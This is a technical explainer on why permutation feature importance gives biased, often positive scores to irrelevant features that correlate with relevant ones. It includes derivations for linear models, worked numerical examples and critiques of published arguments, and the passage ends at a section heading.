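# Why permutation importance gives false positives for correlated features that have no effect

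## What is permutation importance, and what counts as a false positive?

Permutation importance measures how much a trained prediction model depends on each of its inputs, called features. A model might predict an outcome such as a patient's blood pressure from the features age, weight and diet. To score one feature, such as weight, an analyst shuffles its values among the patients in a dataset and checks how much worse the model's predictions become. A large loss of accuracy means that the model was using the feature, and no loss means that it was not.

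Researchers often go further and read the score as evidence about the world: weight scored high, so weight matters for blood pressure. That reading can fail when features correlate, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. A feature that adds nothing to the prediction can score above zero because it correlates with one that does, and an analyst who then declares it important has a false positive. (Whether the fault lies with the score or with the reading is disputed.)

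### The procedure

The data come as a table with one row per patient, one column per feature and a column for the outcome. The analyst splits the rows at random into a training set of $n_{train}$ rows, for fitting the model, and a test set of $n_{test}$ rows, for judging it. Then:

1. Fit the model on the training set. It stays fixed from here on.
2. Predict the outcome for every test row and record the average error.
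3. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ across the test rows, leaving the outcome and all the other columns in place.
4. Predict again with the same model, without retraining, and record the new average error.
5. Subtract the old error from the new one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh shuffles, average the differences, and move on to the next feature.

The guide to the Python library scikit-learn, scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, outlines essentially this loop. When the outcome is a number and the error is the squared error, one shuffle gives the score

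$$PI_j = \frac{1}{n_{test}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{test}} \left[ \left(y_i - \hat{f}(x_i^{(j)})\right)^2 - \left(y_i - \hat{f}(x_i)\right)^2 \right]$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome in test row $i$, $x_i$ holds that row's feature values, $x_i^{(j)}$ is the same row with a shuffled value in position $j$, and $\hat{f}$ is the fitted model. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, analyse the score in this form. If the average squared error is 100 before shuffling and 130 after, the score is 30. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two errors instead of subtracting them, which here gives 1.3, and they call the result model reliance, a property of one particular fitted model. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a difference of 0, so the choice between the two does not affect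 which features look irrelevant. The choice of error measure sometimes does matter. scikit-learn warns that different measures can give significantly different importances, particularly when one class of outcome is much rarer than the others.

The scores are computed on a separate test set because a model usually predicts its own training rows too well. Debeer and Strobl (2020) point out in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* that when the error before shuffling is too low, features that contribute nothing get higher scores. Using new rows removes this bias, but not the bias that comes from correlation.

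Breiman (2001) introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests*. A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a different random sample of the training rows, and predicts by vote. Each sample leaves out about a third of the rows, so Breiman needed no separate test set. For each tree, he shuffled one feature's values among the left-out rows and ran those rows down the tree. After doing this for all the trees, he reported the percentage increase in misclassification.

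The difficulty with correlated features already appeared in Breiman's first example, a diabetes dataset with 768 rows and eight features. Feature 2 had by far the highest score, and feature 8 came next. But a forest that used only feature 2 misclassified 29.7% of the rows set aside for testing, and adding feature 8 lowered this only to 29.4%, a difference of about two rows in 768. (All eight features together gave 23.1%.) Breiman attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. He described the extreme case of two identical features: the trees pick each about equally often, so shuffling either one increases the error by the same amount, but adding the second to a model that has the first does not reduce the error.

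The method spread well beyond forests because, as Chamma and colleagues note, it works with any kind of model and requires fitting the model only once. With 100 features and ten shuffles each, an analyst makes 1,000 rounds of predictions, which usually takes little compute. Retraining the model without each feature in turn would instead take 100 further rounds of training, which can be infeasible for a large neural network.

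### Two meanings of "no effect"

A feature can be irrelevant in two senses. Knowing its value alone may not help predict the outcome, or it may give no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call the first the marginal null, $I(X_j; Y) = 0$, and the second the conditional null, $I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$. Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent, and $X_{-j}$ is all the features except feature $j$.

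A noisy copy of a real cause can predict an outcome well on its own, yet add nothing once the cause itself is known. Suppose that the risk of a disease depends on body weight, and that the table holds both the weight measured in the clinic and the weight that patients report from memory, which is the measured weight plus a random error. Reported weight predicts the disease quite well on its own, but it adds nothing to measured weight because the error is unrelated to the disease. One of the simulated datasets of Raskutti and colleagues has this structure. The outcome depends on three features, each of which has a closely correlated copy, and the table also holds twelve unrelated features. When the researchers ranked the features by plain correlation with the outcome, the copies came out as important, although they are irrelevant in every other sense the researchers consider.

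The noisy copy is useless only because the clean original is also in the table. If the table instead held two independent, equally noisy measurements of the same weight, each would help a little, because their average is more accurate than either alone. Whether a feature is conditionally irrelevant therefore depends on which other features the analyst collected.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) uses an example from earlier medical research. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, but the relation disappears after accounting for how ill the patients were to begin with. Hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both, which can make the complications look like the cause of the deaths.

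The two meanings can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the outcome is 1 if two fair coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. One toss alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but it determines the outcome once the other toss is known.

Which meaning is right depends on the situation. Debeer and Strobl imagine a company with two new screening tests for a disease. If clinics can afford only one test, the company should pick the one more strongly related to the disease on its own. If clinics already run an established test and will add one of the new ones, the company should pick the one that adds more to the established test. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for the statistical language R, treats this as a central distinction among importance methods and notes that the information a feature adds to the others is substantially harder to estimate.

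Most of the literature on false positives uses the conditional meaning, under which a null feature gives no information about the outcome once the other features are known. The conditional null is the hypothesis that a given feature is null in this sense. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) makes it a minimal requirement that an importance measure be zero for exactly these features.

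Under this definition, if a table contains the same column twice, each copy is a null feature given the other, however important the information in it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the rest. A null feature can also have a causal effect. If a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, and blood pressure is in the table, then the drug is a null feature for predicting strokes, even though giving the drug prevents them.

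### Counting the errors

Chance alone will put the score of a useless, or null, feature a little above or below zero, so a positive score is not enough to show that a feature is important. Analysts use a significance test to check whether the score is further above zero than chance would plausibly put it. Declaring a null feature important is a false positive, or type-I error, and a test at the 5% level should do this for 5% of null features.

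The false discovery rate, unlike the type-I error rate, is the expected share of null features among the features the analyst declares important. Take 100 features, of which 80 are null and 20 matter. A valid test at the 5% level flags about 4 of the null features. If it also finds 16 of the 20 that matter, the analyst reports 20 discoveries, of which 4 are false. The false discovery rate is then about 20%, even though the type-I error rate is 5%, as intended. If correlation among the features raises the type-I error rate to 30%, the test flags about 24 null features along with the 16 real ones, so about 24 of the 40 reported discoveries are false.

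### Shuffling breaks two links

Why should correlation among the features matter at all, when the shuffle touches only one of them? Strobl and colleagues answered by asking what would have to be true for the shuffle to make no difference. Write $Z$ for all the features other than $X_j$. After shuffling, $X_j$ has the same spread of values as before, and the outcome $Y$ still goes with the same $Z$, but $X_j$ no longer has any relation to either of them. In terms of probabilities, shuffling replaces the true joint distribution $P(Y, X_j, Z)$ with the product $P(Y, Z) \cdot P(X_j)$. The two agree only if $X_j$ was independent of the outcome and of the other features to begin with. (Strictly, it must be independent of the two taken together. Each coin in the example above is independent of the outcome and of the other coin separately, and shuffling it still ruins the predictions.)

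Shuffling a feature breaks its link to the outcome, which is what the analyst wants to learn about, but it also breaks the feature's link to the other features. Breaking either link can raise the error. Strobl and colleagues regard only the link to the outcome as interesting here, and they proposed shuffling within groups of rows that have similar values of the other features, which preserves the link among the features.

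Correlation between features can produce a positive score by itself. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives a simulation in which two correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are independent of the outcome and so irrelevant in both senses. A linear model trained on the data still includes the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. In ordinary rows the two features have similar values, so the term nearly cancels and adds little error. Shuffling either feature ends the cancellation and raises the error, so both appear relevant. If both features have variance 1 and correlate at 0.95, for example, the term has a variance of about 0.013 in the original rows and about 0.26 after shuffling, twenty times as much.

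Shuffling can also produce impossible rows. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann shuffles the weekday column in a table of bicycle rentals and gets an ordinary Wednesday marked as a non-working day. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a paper on gamma-ray telescopes, recommends permutation importance on held-out events as more reliable than a score built into the trees, but warns about one feature, a density computed from an image's size, width and length. Shuffling it gives most images a density that contradicts their own dimensions, and the model has never had to make predictions for such images.

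Breaking either link can affect the score only if the model uses the feature. If $\hat{f}$ does not use feature $j$, shuffling it changes no prediction, so the score is exactly zero regardless of the feature's correlations.

### A running example

The smallest case that shows the problem has two features, both with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$y = x_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.6\,e$$

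Here $e$ has variance 1 and is independent of both $x_1$ and the noise in $y$. The feature $x_2$ is a noisy copy of $x_1$, and their correlation is 0.8. It is a null feature because, once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ adds only $e$, which is unrelated to $y$. On its own, $x_2$ is still correlated with $y$, at about 0.57 if the noise in $y$ also has variance 1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use nearly the same setup, with a correlation of 0.6, to show that another popular measure, based on Shapley values from game theory, gives the irrelevant feature a positive score.

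With more than two features, the multiple correlation $R_j$ measures how much feature $j$ overlaps with the rest. It is the correlation between feature $j$ and its best linear prediction from all the other features, and $R_j^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the others account for. In the two-feature case, $R_2$ is 0.8 and $R_2^2$ is 0.64. With more features, $R_j$ can be high even when every pairwise correlation is low. For example, a feature that is the sum of sixteen independent features with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.25 with each of them, but its $R_j$ is 1.

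Shuffling $x_2$ reduces its correlation with $x_1$ from 0.8 to roughly 0. If both features are standard normal, fewer than one row in 10,000 has $x_1$ above 1 and $x_2$ below −1 before the shuffle. Afterward, about one row in 40 does.

The true coefficients in this example are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. A linear model predicts $\hat{w}_1 x_1 + \hat{w}_2 x_2$, with coefficients estimated from $n_{train}$ noisy training rows. If $\hat{w}_2$ were exactly zero, $x_2$ would get a score of exactly zero. But ordinary least squares almost never gives $\hat{w}_2 = 0$, and the resulting score may not shrink to zero as the test set grows.

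## Why does an irrelevant feature's score not vanish as the test set grows?

As the test set grows, part of a null feature's score approaches zero, but another part converges to a fixed number that depends on the errors in the model's coefficients. Those errors come from training, so adding test rows doesn't change them. Chamma and colleagues worked out this number for a simple case in which the outcome is a linear function of the features plus noise, and the analyst trains a linear model once on a fixed training set.

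### Expanding the squared errors

Because feature $j$ is null, its true coefficient $w_j$ is 0, and it drops out of the equation for the outcome:

$$y_i = x_{i,-j}\,w_{-j} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_{i,-j}$ holds row $i$'s values of all the other features, $w_{-j}$ holds their true coefficients, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero that is independent of the features. The model's coefficients differ a little from the true ones, and feature $j$ has one as well:

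$$\hat{f}(x_i) = x_{i,-j}\,\hat{w}_{-j} + \hat{w}_j\,x_{ij}$$

The shuffle gives row $i$ the value $x_{ij}^{\pi}$ for feature $j$. Each row contributes $a^2 - b^2 = (a-b)(a+b)$ to the score, where $a$ is the row's error after shuffling and $b$ is its error before.

The factor $a - b$ is the change in the prediction. The outcome cancels, and so do the contributions of the other features, because the shuffle does not touch them:

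$$a - b = \hat{f}(x_i) - \hat{f}(x_i^{(j)}) = \hat{w}_j\,(x_{ij} - x_{ij}^{\pi})$$

The factor $a + b$ is twice the outcome minus both predictions:

$$a + b = 2\left[x_{i,-j}(w_{-j} - \hat{w}_{-j}) + \varepsilon_i\right] - \hat{w}_j\,(x_{ij} + x_{ij}^{\pi})$$

Multiplying them gives each row's contribution to the score:

$$2\hat{w}_j\,(x_{ij} - x_{ij}^{\pi})\left[x_{i,-j}(w_{-j} - \hat{w}_{-j}) + \varepsilon_i\right] \;-\; \hat{w}_j^2\left[x_{ij}^2 - (x_{ij}^{\pi})^2\right]$$

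The squared terms at the end cancel when the analyst adds up the rows, because shuffling a column only reorders it and so keeps its sum of squares. (The values 1, 2, 3 have a sum of squares of 14 in any order.) What is left is

$$PI_j = \frac{2\hat{w}_j}{n_{test}}\left\langle x_j - x_j^{\pi},\; X_{-j}(w_{-j} - \hat{w}_{-j}) + \varepsilon \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply row by row and add up", and $X_{-j}$ is the test table without column $j$. The formula holds exactly for any test set and any shuffle.

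The expression after the comma, which we call the leftover, is the outcome minus the part of the prediction that comes from the other features. It consists of noise plus the prediction error caused by errors in the other coefficients. The score of a null feature is therefore $2\hat{w}_j$ times the average product of the leftover and the amount by which the shuffle lowered the feature's value.

### What shrinks and what stays

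Multiplying out the brackets gives four averages over the test rows, each of which the formula then multiplies by $2\hat{w}_j$. Their behaviour as $n_{test}$ grows is as follows, for features with mean zero:

| Average over the test rows | Tends to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $x_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i$ | 0 | The noise is unrelated to feature $j$ |
| $-x_{ij}^{\pi}\,\varepsilon_i$ | 0 | The noise is unrelated to the shuffled values too |
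| $-x_{ij}^{\pi}\,x_{i,-j}(w_{-j} - \hat{w}_{-j})$ | 0 | Shuffling broke the link between feature $j$ and the other features |
| $x_{ij}\,x_{i,-j}(w_{-j} - \hat{w}_{-j})$ | $u^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(X_{-j})(w_{-j} - \hat{w}_{-j})$ | In the original rows that link is intact |

The averages that tend to zero do so at the rate $1/\sqrt{n_{test}}$, the usual rate for an average of independent rows, so a hundred times as many test rows make them about ten times smaller. The average in the last row of the table also settles down, but at a value other than zero. To express that value, Chamma and colleagues write feature $j$ as $x_j = X_{-j}u + \delta$, where $u$ holds the coefficients for predicting it from the other features and $\delta$ is a remainder independent of them. The score then converges to

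$$2\hat{w}_j\,u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_{-j})\,(w_{-j} - \hat{w}_{-j})$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(X_{-j})$ is the table of variances and covariances among the other features. The product $u^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(X_{-j})$ is just the list of covariances between feature $j$ and each of the others. To get the limit by hand, multiply each covariance by the error in that feature's coefficient, add up the products, and multiply the total by $2\hat{w}_j$.

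The result does not require the features to have mean zero, a condition that Chamma and colleagues do not state. If the features have other means, the averages in the last two rows of the table each gain a constant, and the two constants cancel. An error in the model's intercept has no effect either, because the differences $x_{ij} - x_{ij}^{\pi}$ add up to zero.

Fisher and colleagues had already proved a more general formula, which serves as an independent check. For any fixed linear model, whether or not the true relation is linear, they showed that shuffling feature $j$ raises the expected squared error by

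$$2\hat{w}_j\left[\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_j) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, X_{-j})\,\hat{w}_{-j}\right]$$

When the true relationship is linear and feature $j$ is null, its covariance with the outcome comes entirely through the other features and equals $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, X_{-j})\,w_{-j}$. Substituting this covariance gives the same limit.

The limit differs from zero only if the model puts some weight on the null feature, the other coefficients contain errors, and the null feature correlates with the part of the outcome that those errors leave unexplained. Correlation with some other feature is not enough. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, the null feature $x_2$ correlates with $x_1$ but not with $x_3$, and the model is $x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.9x_3$. The weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both wrong, but the score of $x_2$ still goes to zero because $x_3$, the only other feature with a wrong weight,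 is uncorrelated with $x_2$.

The formula also applies to the model with the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, where neither feature was related to the outcome. For $x_1$, the fitted weight is 0.36, and the error in the other coefficient is $0 - (-0.36) = 0.36$. With a correlation of 0.95, the score approaches $2 \times 0.36 \times 0.95 \times 0.36 \approx 0.25$ as the test set grows. This matches the rise in the term's variance from 0.013 to 0.26 when $x_1$ is shuffled.

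### The running example, solved

In the running example, $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, and the null feature $x_2$ correlates with $x_1$ at 0.8. Suppose that training produces the model

$$\hat{y} = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

This is a good model. Its error beyond the unavoidable noise is $0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$, and most of this cancels because the two features usually have similar values. The average squared error beyond the noise is $0.01 \times (1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8) = 0.004$. After the shuffle, the two features are unrelated, so the errors no longer cancel on average and this value rises to $0.01 \times (1 + 1) = 0.020$. As the test set grows, the score of $x_2$ approaches the difference, 0.016. The limit formula gives the same value, $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.016$.

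Changing one ingredient at a time shows how much depends on the coefficients that training happened to produce:

| Model | Correlation | Excess error before shuffling $x_2$ | Excess error after | Score settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| $0.9x_1$ | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| $1.0x_1 + 0.1x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
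| $1.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.020 | −0.016 |

With a weight of 0.9 on $x_1$, the model gives the true cause too little weight, and the 0.1 on $x_2$ makes up part of the shortfall. In that sense the model uses $x_2$ as a stand-in for the missing tenth of $x_1$, so shuffling $x_2$ makes the predictions worse. If the weight on $x_1$ is 1.1 instead, the prediction already overshoots, and $x_2$ pushes it further in the same direction. Shuffling $x_2$ then improves the predictions, and the score is negative.

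So the bias can have either sign, although least squares produces the positive case more often. When two features are positively correlated, a training sample whose noise pushes one coefficient up tends to push the other down. In the running example the two errors have a correlation of about −0.8 across training sets, and the score settles at a positive value for roughly four training sets in five. Chamma and colleagues conclude from their limit that the procedure will lead to false positives. That is right on average, but it does not hold for every fitted model: a test that looks only for scores above zero will not flag a null feature whose score settles below it. (How large the bias typically is depends strongly on the correlation.)

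A score of 0.016 may seem too small to bother with. If the noise has variance 1, the average error rises only from 1.004 to 1.020, and shuffling $x_1$ raises it by 1.656, about a hundred times as much. An analyst who ranks the features would put them in the right order. But a significance test may still declare $x_2$ important, depending on $n_{test}$. The next table gives the typical size of the chance fluctuation (its standard deviation) around 0.016, for normally distributed features and noise of variance 1:

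| Test rows | Fluctuation with one shuffle | Fluctuation averaged over many shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0064 |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 |
| 100,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

With 100 test rows, the bias is smaller than the fluctuation and would often go unnoticed. With 10,000 rows and one shuffle, it is nearly six times the fluctuation, so $x_2$ would almost certainly test as important. For a model like this one, collecting more test data makes a false positive more likely. Extra shuffles have a similar effect because they average out the randomness of the shuffling but don't reduce the bias of 0.016.

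### Two arguments that the score should vanish

Mi, Zou and colleagues (2021) proposed PermFIT, a significance test based on permutation importance, in *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models*. They argued that a null feature's score goes to zero. They wrote the score as the average squared distance between the true regression function (the average outcome for each combination of feature values) and the model's predictions after shuffling the feature, minus the same average before shuffling, plus an average that involves the noise. They expected all three averages to converge to zero as the number of rows $N$ goes to infinity, provided the model is universally consistent, meaning that it approaches the true regression function as data accumulate, whatever that function is.

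The difficulty is what $N$ counts. At that point in their argument, the same $N$ rows serve both to fit the model and to score it, so a larger $N$ also means a better model. On that reading the claim is reasonable. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that in a linear model the coefficients of null features converge to zero as the training data grow, and the score then goes with them. (How quickly this happens in practice, and for which models, is a separate matter.)

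But Mi and colleagues then changed the procedure to avoid bias from overfitting, fitting the model on one part of the data and scoring it on another. The numbers of training and test rows now matter separately, and only more training rows bring the model closer to the truth. With the training set fixed, the noise term still vanishes as test rows accumulate, but in the running example the two distances settle at 0.020 and 0.004, so their difference stays at 0.016. Splitting the data does not remove this difference, because 0.020 and 0.004 are already errors on new rows. Chamma and colleagues make the same objection, that the claim about $n_{test}$ fails while the training set is fixed. In Mi and colleagues' own simulations, PermFIT flagged null features too often when they correlated strongly with real causes.

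Mi and colleagues chose a sensible target, because a null feature's permutation importance would be exactly zero if it were computed from the true regression function. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this an advantage of the measure, but add that, to their knowledge, no fully valid test for the measure exists.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) make a similar argument in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*. They measure permutation importance as the square root of the rise in error, and derive that in linear regression it equals the feature's true coefficient times $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$. The formula gives a null feature a score of zero, however strongly it correlates with the others. The derivation assumes that the fitted coefficients equal the true ones. They concede that this may seem dubious, but argue that any errors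 in the coefficients inflate the squared error both before and after shuffling, so the effect on the difference is "likely negligible".

Errors in the coefficients do inflate both, but not equally. In the running example they add 0.004 before the shuffle and 0.020 after it. For a feature with a real effect the assumption does little harm: the formula gives $x_1$ an importance of 1.41, and the model with weights 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.29. For $x_2$, the formula gives 0 and the model gives $\sqrt{0.016} \approx 0.13$. Taking the square root makes the false score look larger, since it is now about a tenth of the score of $x_1$ instead of a hundredth. (When the rise in error is negative, as with the weight of 1.1, the square root does not exist.)

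Bladen and colleagues' simulations supported their formula across many levels of correlation but could not have exposed this problem. Every feature in the simulated data had the same coefficient, so none was irrelevant.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, study what happens when an analyst uses a trained model's error on test data to estimate the error of the best possible model. They split the mistake in this estimate into two parts. One comes from having a finite test set and shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. The other is the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model predicts on average than the best possible one. They argue that the excess risk is usually the larger part for complex models. In the running example it is the 0.004. Permutation importance subtracts one error from another, so the excess risk would cancel if it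 were the same in both. With correlated features it generally is not, because the shuffled rows come from a different distribution than the rows on which the model learned its coefficients.

### Scoring on the training data

An analyst who skips the test set and shuffles the training rows instead gets a different result. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give it as their Theorem 1. For a linear model that least squares fitted to the same rows, the score, averaged over all possible shuffles and written as a total over the rows, is

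$$2\hat{w}_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean. This is a sum of squares times a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the fitted coefficient is zero or the feature is constant. The other features do not appear in it at all. They matter only through their influence on $\hat{w}_j$.

The proof starts from a formula for the score that holds for any model on any data. For each row, the rise in squared error equals the squared change in the prediction plus twice the product of the residual, $y_i - \hat{f}(x_i)$, and $\hat{f}(x_i) - \hat{f}(x_i^{(j)})$. On the training rows, least squares makes the residuals exactly uncorrelated with every feature. The products therefore add up to zero on average over the shuffles, and only the squared changes remain.

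On new rows the residuals have no such property, and this accounts for the whole difference between the two formulas. The test score settles at

$$2\hat{w}_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j) + 2\hat{w}_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\; y - \hat{y})$$

whose left-hand term is the training score per row. In the running example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, that term is 0.020. The residual on new rows is $0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$ plus noise, and its covariance with $x_2$ is $0.08 - 0.10 = -0.02$, so the correction is $-0.004$ and the test score settles at 0.016. With the same weights and no correlation between the features, the correction is $-0.020$, which cancels the training score exactly. With a weight of 1.1 on $x_1$ and the correlation back at 0.8, the correction is $-0.036$, and the result is the −0.016 in the table.

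Scoring on the training rows would give $x_2$ about 0.020 per row in all three cases, even when it is unrelated to everything else in the table. Scoring on a test set removes all of this false importance for a null feature that is independent of the others. If the null feature is correlated with the others, its score shrinks but stays positive when the model uses it as a stand-in for them, and falls below zero when it adds to an existing error.

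Hooker and Mentch conclude from their theorem that permutation importance is accurate for linear models regardless of correlation, and misleads only when flexible models such as random forests meet correlated features. This seems to conflict with Chamma and colleagues, who found false positives in a linear model, but Hooker and Mentch tested only how the scores rank features. They simulated ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9, and found that a linear model's scores ranked the features in the order of their true coefficients. However, both correlated features had real effects, and the only null feature was independent of the rest. With 2,000 rows and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the null feature's fitted coefficient would typically be around 0.008, against 0.5 for the weakest real feature, so it was bound to come last. The experiment supports using a linear model's scores to rank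 features, but it did not test whether a correlated null feature's score can be told apart from zero.

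## How does the bias depend on the correlations among the features?

For a fixed linear model, a null feature's score converges to twice its fitted weight times its covariance with the part of the outcome that the other weights miss. Only the part of $x_j$ that the other features predict linearly contributes to this covariance, because the remainder $\delta$ is unrelated to them. The bias therefore depends on how well all the other features together predict $x_j$, which the multiple correlation $R_j$ measures. No single pairwise correlation determines $R_j$, as the example with the sum of sixteen independent features showed.

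The direction of the errors in the weights matters too. Take an outcome $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, and a null feature $x_3$ that correlates with each of them at 0.5. Every weight in the models below is wrong by 0.1:

| Model | Score of $x_3$ settles at |
|---|---|
| $0.9x_1 + 0.9x_2 + 0.1x_3$ | 0.020 |
| $0.9x_1 + 1.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ | 0 |
| $1.1x_1 + 1.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ | −0.020 |

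The prediction of $x_3$ from the other features is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. In the top row, the model misses $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which is proportional to this prediction, so $x_3$ can substitute for it. In the middle row, the model misses $0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$, which is uncorrelated with $x_3$.

### The average bias

Since the errors come from the training sample, the typical bias is an average over training samples. Chamma and colleagues stop at the limit for one fixed training set, but the average takes only a short calculation in the standard textbook case. The outcome is linear in the features, least squares fits the weights, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, every feature has variance 1, and $n_{train}$ is much larger than the number of features. (Setting the variances to 1 loses nothing. Recording a feature in grams instead of kilograms changes its weight to match and leaves its score alone.)

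In this case the weights are right on average, and their errors have the covariances $(\sigma^2/n_{train})\,\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations among the features and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is its matrix inverse. The score of a null feature on a large test set, as derived above, is

$$2\hat{w}_j^2 + 2\hat{w}_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\; y - \hat{y})$$

The true weight is 0, so $\hat{w}_j$ consists entirely of error, and the average of $2\hat{w}_j^2$ is twice the variance of $\hat{w}_j$. The variance is $\sigma^2/n_{train}$ times the $j$-th diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which equals $1/(1 - R_j^2)$. Statisticians call this entry the variance inflation factor, because correlation with the other features raises the variance of the fitted weight by that factor.

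For the remaining term, the residual $y - \hat{y}$ on new rows is noise minus each feature times the error in its weight. Its covariance with $x_j$ is therefore minus the sum, over all features $k$, of $\Sigma_{jk}$ times the error in weight $k$. Multiplying by $\hat{w}_j$ and averaging gives

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{train}} \sum_k \Sigma_{jk}\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{kj} = -\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{train}}$$

because the sum is a diagonal entry of $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}$, the identity matrix. The correlations have dropped out. Adding the two averages gives

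$$\text{average bias} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n_{train}}\left(\frac{1}{1 - R_j^2} - 1\right) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n_{train}} \cdot \frac{R_j^2}{1 - R_j^2}$$

So the average bias is proportional to the variance inflation factor minus one. Scoring on the training rows would make it proportional to the factor itself, and scoring on a test set lowers the average importance of every null feature by the same amount, $2\sigma^2/n_{train}$.

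In the running example, $R_2^2$ is 0.64 and the inflation factor is 2.78. With noise of variance 1 and 300 training rows, the average bias is $\frac{2}{300} \times 1.78 \approx 0.012$. The standard deviation of $\hat{w}_2$ is about 0.096, so the weight of 0.1 assumed earlier, which gives a bias of 0.016, is not unusual. The bias varies a lot between training sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.019 (1.6 times its mean) if the errors are normally distributed.

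A weight that is right on average can still produce a score that is too high on average, because the score depends on the square of the weight. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) simulates twelve features, using a design introduced by Strobl and colleagues. Four of the features correlate with each other at 0.9. Three of those four affect the outcome, and the fourth, $x_4$, is a null feature. A linear regression on all twelve features gave $x_4$ an average weight of 0.001, close to the true value of zero, while a regression on $x_4$ alone gave it 10.8. But the inflation factor of $x_4$ in the full regression is 7.6, so its weight varies widely around zero from one training set to the next, and its permutation importance would be positive on average.

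The formula does not include the true weights of the other features, so in a correctly specified linear regression, a null feature gets the same average bias whether or not its correlated partners affect the outcome. Random forests behaved differently in the simulation by Nicodemus and colleagues. When some of its partners affected the outcome, $x_4$ scored well above the uncorrelated null features. When the researchers set all twelve weights to zero and kept the correlations, the correlated features scored only about 0.014 higher than the rest, which they consider negligible.

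### How often the bias is positive

The formula gives the average, but any one model's bias may be negative. To find how often it is positive, write the limit as $2\hat{w}_j m$, where $m$ is the covariance of $x_j$ with the part of the outcome that the other weights miss. The bias is positive when $\hat{w}_j$ and $m$ have the same sign. Across training sets both are approximately normal with mean zero. In units of $\sigma^2/n_{train}$, and writing VIF for the variance inflation factor, the variance of $\hat{w}_j$ is VIF, the variance of $m$ is VIF − 1, and their covariance is also VIF − 1. Their correlation is therefore

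$$\frac{\text{VIF} - 1}{\sqrt{\text{VIF}\,(\text{VIF} - 1)}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\text{VIF}}} = R_j$$

Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $R_j$ have the same sign with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \arcsin(R_j)/\pi$, a classical result. The table puts this next to the size of the bias:

| $R_j$ | Variance inflation factor | Average bias, in units of $2\sigma^2/n_{train}$ | Training sets with a positive bias |
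|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1.78 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.26 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 9.26 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 95% |

At low $R_j$, positive and negative cases are about equally common and the bias is tiny. As $R_j$ increases, the bias grows much faster than the share of positive cases. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 raises that share from 80% to 95% but multiplies the average bias by about 28. The sign of the correlations makes no difference, because a null feature has the same $R_j$ whether it rises or falls as its partner rises.

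Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested more flexible models on simulated data with correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Null features generally had negligible importance, but in some highly correlated settings they had a small positive importance in a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, well below that of the relevant features.

### Many weak correlations add up

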